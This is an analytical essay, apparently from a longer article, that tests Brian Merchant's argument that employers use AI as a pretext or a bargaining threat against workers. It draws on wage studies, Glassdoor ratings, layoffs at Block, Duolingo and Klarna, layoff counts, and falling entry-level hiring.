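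Glassdoor's June study is the hardest result to reconcile with Merchant's view. Its economists compared overall ratings before and after the arrival of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and in all the others. If AI were making exposed jobs worse, their ratings should have fallen further. The economists found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' changes in ratings, even for people early in their careers. But a more detailed breakdown from earlier Glassdoor research, described by the trade site Outsource Accelerator, showed larger declines in how translators, software engineers and copywriters rated their career opportunities. So AI may be hurting a few occupations badly while having little effect on the average. It may also be making people unhappy across all occupations, which this comparison would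 miss. But the Conference Board, a business research group, found job satisfaction at a record high in 2026. Workers who felt threatened by AI scored more than 25 points lower on measures such as engagement and intent to stay, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

### Pay and workload

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalism, software development and customer support. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official records. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time.

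This is strong evidence that AI was not already cutting employees' pay across the exposed occupations. It doesn't refute what the translators say, because they were not among the occupations studied and often work freelance, with no salary to protect them. Danish unions are also strong, so employers there may find it harder to use a new tool to cut wages. The surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's programming on their own. Burn-Murdoch's figures for freelancers are much worse. The number of new translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT came out.

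Recorded hours also don't show whether people work harder during them or answer messages at home. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Jiang, Park and colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The effect was larger where AI made monitoring more efficient and where workers had little bargaining power. That is close to what Merchant would predict. But most of those years came before generative AI, and the study measured exposure by occupation, not whether a given person used AI.

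Studies of people using AI on the job have often found gains, especially for beginners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became both faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Customers also treated the agents more politely. Cui and colleagues, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), ran field experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased the number of tasks they completed by about 26 percent, with larger gains for the less experienced.

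These results are evidence against the claim that AI generally makes people worse at their jobs or their jobs less pleasant, but they are less clearly evidence against Merchant's argument about wages. If a beginner with an AI assistant can do nearly what a veteran does, the employer has less reason to pay the veteran extra. A tool that teaches new staff faster can therefore deskill the job in the historian's sense, by making experienced people easier to replace. Whether it lowers their pay depends on who gets the benefit. Keum and Wang argue that managers decide this, because they control whether higher output leads to better pay or just to higher targets.

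### AI as a bargaining threat

Merchant gave Bateman no figures for his claim that managers use AI as leverage against raises and unions. The claim makes economic sense, though.

Suppose, in another invented case, that a client would pay up to $400 for an illustrator's picture if there were no other way to get one. Now an AI system offers a worse picture, worth $250 to the same client, at almost no cost. The client will pay the illustrator at most $150, because at any higher price the AI picture is the better deal. The illustrator's highest possible fee has dropped by $250, even if the client never uses the AI. A manager's threat works the same way, and even a bluff can work until the workers find out that the software can't do the job.

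Beyond testimony, the evidence that employers do this is indirect. Keum and Wang cite earlier research, including some of their own, which found that previous waves of automation weakened workers' bargaining power. In their own analysis, staff below executive level gave lower ratings for leadership and culture at companies whose executives had mentioned AI more over the previous three years. But the same staff did not rate their pay or work-life balance significantly lower, which is where the effects of a successful threat ought to appear. Workers with the least power do seem to feel the most pressure to use AI. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, reports in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) that 45 percent of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressured to use it. Telling employees to use AI is different from telling them that it will replace them, though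 some bosses have surely done both.

The slow job market makes the claim harder to test, because employees who can't find another job have little leverage whether or not their boss mentions AI. Glassdoor reports that applicants turned down only 21.4 percent of job offers in early 2026, about five percentage points less than a year earlier. It lists war, tariffs, interest rates and AI among the reasons hiring has slowed.

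## Is AI a pretext for layoffs, or is it replacing workers?

Suppose a company lays off 20 of its 50 customer service agents and says that AI made this possible. It could issue the same press release in three different situations. A chatbot may already be answering the questions those 20 people used to answer, in which case AI has replaced them. Or the chatbot is new, and the company is betting that it will be able to do their work by next year. Or sales are down, the company needs to save money, and it credits the chatbot because that is a more flattering explanation, a practice known as AI washing.

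Merchant's claim that AI is a pretext for layoffs depends on AI washing being common. Layoffs made as a bet on AI fit the claim poorly, because a manager who sincerely expects the software to do the work isn't making an excuse. But the forecasts that Merchant calls a permission structure may have encouraged the bet.

Sam Altman's remark on AI washing, which Merchant likes to cite, supports him only in part. Altman made the remark to the Indian channel CNBC-TV18 in February 2026. He also said then that he didn't know how common the practice was, that AI was really displacing some workers, and that he expected the effect to become more noticeable within a few years.

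### Merchant's examples

In the spring of 2025 Merchant pointed to Duolingo, the language-learning app, as a sign that the AI jobs crisis "is here, now". The company had announced it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. A former contractor told Merchant that the policy wasn't new. Duolingo had cut about 10 percent of its contractors at the end of 2023 by not renewing their contracts when they expired, and Merchant reported another round of cuts in October 2024. A spokesperson said of the 2023 cuts that the company needed fewer people for that kind of work and that "part of that could be attributed to AI", according to Tech.co's *Duolingo Sounds AI Layoffs Alarm as Human Translators Replaced*.

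The 2025 announcement caused a backlash, and Luis von Ahn, the chief executive, soon said that Duolingo was "continuing to hire" (Ivanova, 2025). In August he said, "We've never laid off any full-time employees." He added that contractor numbers had always risen and fallen with the company's needs, according to Coacci (2025), in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’*. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer Merchant's complaint, because the people who lost their work were contractors. By the company's own account, AI took over part of their work, so Duolingo is mainly a case of replacement. It supports what Merchant says about casual workers better than what he says about pretexts. Coacci also cites an MIT report which found that AI was mostly displacing outsourced and offshore work, while full-time jobs at home were largely safe.

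In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, though it kept the chatbot.

Business Insider, which laid off about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, is harder to classify. Barbara Peng, its chief executive, told employees in a memo that the company was going all in on AI. But she also said that the business had to be able to survive sharp drops in traffic, and that it was giving up most of its shopping coverage. Those reasons would have been enough for a layoff without any AI in the newsroom. AI outside the newsroom may still have contributed, since people who read an AI summary in search results have less reason to click on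 the article.

Merchant's most political example is Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which he said fired tens of thousands of federal employees in the name of an AI-first strategy. There is little sign that software took over their work. But the Trump administration mostly defended the cuts as a way to eliminate waste, so AI was a minor part of the justification.

IgniteTech, a business software company, fits Merchant's view better than any of these, though as a case of labor discipline. It laid off 80 percent of its staff because they weren't adapting to AI fast enough, and its chief executive told Fortune he would do it again. The company fired them for not going along with AI, not because AI had taken over their jobs or to hide some other motive.

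### Block

Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, is a much larger case. On February 26, 2026, its co-founder Jack Dorsey announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with "smaller and flatter teams" had changed what it takes to run a company. He expected most other companies to make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Block's shares rose nearly 18 percent the next day. Merchant does not appear to have written an article about Block, though it tests his view better than most of the companies he has written about.

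Block had plenty of other reasons to cut jobs. It had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and its share price had fallen 40 percent since early 2025, according to Slashdot's *Jack Dorsey's Block Accused of 'AI-Washing'*. Zachary Gunn, a financial analyst, thought the layoffs had more to do with years of bloat than with AI. Dorsey admitted to overhiring during the pandemic, when he built separate organizations for Square and Cash App. In a post quoted by DL News, he said the company had corrected this in mid-2024. Block still had more than two and a half times as many employees as in 2019.

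Aaron Zamost, who ran communications for Dorsey's company until 2020, heard from former colleagues that Block had shrunk its policy team and eliminated diversity and inclusion roles. Gizmodo's *The Curious Case of the Block AI Layoffs* quotes his conclusion that this looked like "standard prioritization and cost management". It is hard to see how a coding assistant would make a policy team unnecessary. Other Block workers said that AI could not do their jobs. But a data analyst laid off in the same round told Business Insider that AI was already automating much of the work, according to Jezebel's *Citing AI, Jack Dorsey Fired 40% of His Staff*. All of these accounts may be right, because the 4,000 people laid off did many different jobs.

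Dorsey's account of the decision is more revealing than the announcement. He and other leaders tried new AI tools over the winter holidays and decided that the company had to change. They then asked what "minimal number of people" they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet their promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They left themselves a margin in case they had made mistakes, "which we did", Dorsey said in a podcast quoted in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026). The whole process took about three weeks.

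A bloated company could ask the first two of those questions without any AI, and would probably find that it could manage with fewer people. Dorsey also said he wanted to act before the company was forced to, so he was cutting partly for what he expected AI to do later. Block's layoffs look most like a bet on AI by a company that already had more staff than it needed. Dorsey seems to believe what he says, so the layoffs are probably not pure AI washing, but Block hasn't shown that AI took over the work of 4,000 people.

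The results since then don't settle the matter. In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter gross profit rose 22 percent from a year earlier. But *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where consumer loans grew 40 percent. A lender can make more or larger loans without hiring proportionally more people, whether or not it uses new AI.

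Block's preferred measure, gross profit per employee, also doesn't show whether AI is replacing workers. The company aims for $2 million per employee, four times the 2019 level, according to Fintech Brain Food's *The AI Doom Loop*. In 2025 it made $10.36 billion in gross profit with about 10,000 people, or roughly $1 million each. Its latest forecast for 2026 is $12.63 billion, or about $2.1 million each for 6,000 people. The layoffs and the growth in lending would produce this figure even if nobody at Block used AI.

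On November 4, Block began cutting again. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* relays Business Insider's account of the notice to employees, which covered customer operations, risk operations and a department that produces training material. Block has not said how many people the cuts affect. In February, Dorsey had argued for one big cut because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. The notice referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not mention AI. Answering customers and checking transactions for fraud are among the jobs at Block that AI is most likely to be able to do, so the company may have named AI when it cut the policy team but not when AI was the real reason.

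By September the February layoffs had cost Block $495 million, mainly in one-off expenses, and the company expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year. If the business holds up, those savings will cover the expense in about seven months, even if AI never does the work. This supports Merchant's view that managers can profit from AI before anyone knows how good it is.

### What layoff counts can show

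Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs, publishes the best-known count of announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Vishalblog's *AI Automation and the Labor Market 2025-2026* reports that the firm counted 1,206,374 announced cuts in 2025, of which employers attributed 54,836, or 4.5 percent, to AI. DOGE was the most common reason. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026.

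These figures are based on what employers say, so they include AI washing and miss companies that replace people quietly. They count all 4,000 jobs cut at Block as AI layoffs, including the diversity staff, but leave out Duolingo's contractors because companies don't announce when contracts end. Oxford Economics found in January 2026 that many of the layoffs chief executives had blamed on AI were corrections for overhiring. That is good evidence for Merchant, although it predates Block's announcement and most of this year's improvement in AI software.

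The total is also small. Goldman's figure works out at about 5,000 people a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million in an ordinary month. AI washing could therefore explain at most about 0.3 percent of layoffs, and the announced layoffs would be far from a jobs apocalypse even if AI caused all of them. Merchant may be right about many of the companies that make headlines, but most employers evidently lay people off without mentioning AI.

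### The people nobody hired

The clearest sign of trouble is among people at the start of their careers. In the August 2026 version of a Stanford study of payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work (Lorica, 2026, *AI and the Job Market*). This is a gap between two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young people in those occupations lost their jobs. For example, if employment in less exposed work had grown from 100 to 110, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen 11 percent, from 100 to 89.

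Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, with little or no increase in firing. In Canada, too, people in exposed occupations have become less likely to find work compared with people in unexposed ones, but the two groups still leave or lose jobs at similar rates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies adopting AI were much more likely to retrain employees than to lay them off.

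A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US found a similar pattern among office workers of all ages. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people employers never hired, and names AI only as a possible cause.

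That caution is sensible because the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. Lorica points out that junior hiring was weakening before ChatGPT, and that higher interest rates, remote work and the slump in the technology industry affected the same people in the same years. The Stanford comparison controls for anything that affected AI-exposed and less exposed occupations equally, but higher interest rates may have hurt software companies more than hospitals.

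Merchant's argument about pretexts doesn't fit a cut in hiring very well. If 15 percent of a 100-person department leaves each year and the company stops replacing them, the department shrinks to 85 people after one year and about 72 after two, without any layoffs. The company doesn't need a pretext, because it has nothing to announce and the people it would have hired never learn that those jobs might have existed.

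These findings don't fit mass firing either. If some of the people who don't get office jobs take other work or stay in college, unemployment rises less than it would after layoffs. But having fewer people start in office jobs could still do great harm over time, since accountants, for example, need to work in junior roles before they can become senior.

Merchant's older point, that managers make these decisions, still holds. Someone chose not to fill those posts, and Duolingo said in a 2025 memo that a team would get more people only if it could not automate more of its work. But his remedies do less for applicants. A union contract protects union members from bad uses of AI, and California's new law on layoffs caused by AI provides information to people who already have jobs. A 22-year-old applicant gets neither the protection nor the information, although the law's study of hiring may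 at least show how many such applicants there are.

### Lovely's objection from the left

The journalist Garrison Lovely dislikes the AI industry about as much as Merchant does, but he takes its ambitions more seriously. In his book *Obsolete*, from which Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) is adapted, he argues that the industry is trying to build machines that can do everyone's job. His argument isn't aimed at Merchant in particular. He agrees that automation weakens workers' bargaining power and helps bosses watch them, but he thinks this control is one attraction of a project whose aim is to replace workers. Lovely cites a survey of more than a thousand large employers, over 40 percent of which planned to reduce their workforce by 2030 because of automation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told him that chief executives will automate jobs "as fast as they possibly can".

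Martin Ford, who has written about automation for years, makes a similar argument from the industry's finances in *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published in In These Times. Four technology companies spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025, and they will eventually need to earn that money back. Ford quotes Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all human labor, as saying that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. Even a small share of that would justify many data centers. Selling managers a way to frighten their staff seems much less likely to bring in enough money.

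Merchant could fairly answer that investors' hopes are weak evidence of what the software does at work, and that the survey is too, since employers often don't carry out their plans. But Lovely's objection is mainly about the future. If he is right, degraded work is a stage on the way to replacement, and a movement that bargains only over how bosses use AI may win good terms for jobs that then disappear.

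Some of this year's software projects make his case stronger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. One engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. According to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Merchant's comparison with the wide frame doesn't describe these projects well.

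A rewrite is an unusually good task for AI, though, because the old program shows exactly what the new one has to do, while most jobs include work that nobody has specified in advance. Many companies would also never have paid a team to do a rewrite, so the AI did not necessarily take anyone's job. Lorica reports that in the median occupation where people use AI at all, they use it for about 21 percent of tasks, and that only about 3 percent of occupations use it for more than three-quarters of their tasks. These figures measure current use, which is probably less than what AI could do.

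AI can also both replace and discipline the same worker. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Lovely's book, describes a software engineer who dreads hearing "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" in meetings. Claude usually solves the problem within minutes. He still has his job, but his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, and he feels that anyone could take his place. He would be in a poor position to ask for a raise because the software works.

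### Would an excuse wear out?

In July, Merchant told Bateman that the question was what management could do with a technology, however powerful it was. Bateman then suggested that if companies were only using AI as an excuse and the technology flopped, the whole thing would "burn itself out" fairly quickly. Merchant replied that he would not call AI useless, and that the open question was how far automation could spread and whether it would be profitable.

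This is a fair reply, but it concedes part of the argument. Bateman is right that a company can't run for long on work that nobody is doing, as Klarna found when its service got worse. But a company that never needed the people it laid off can blame AI once and keep the savings permanently, even if the excuse later becomes embarrassing. Executives can evidently also find a new explanation when an old one stops working. Malik (2026) notes that Amazon called its earlier cuts "right-sizing" and Meta had a "Year of Efficiency" before anyone became "AI-native".

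Merchant also told Bateman that companies' enthusiasm for imposing AI on staff might be fading, because they were complaining that they spent too much on it. Some of these companies will probably rehire. But the software has improved a great deal since Duolingo and Klarna made their first cuts, and a company that used AI as an excuse for layoffs in 2024 may now be able to use it to do the work.
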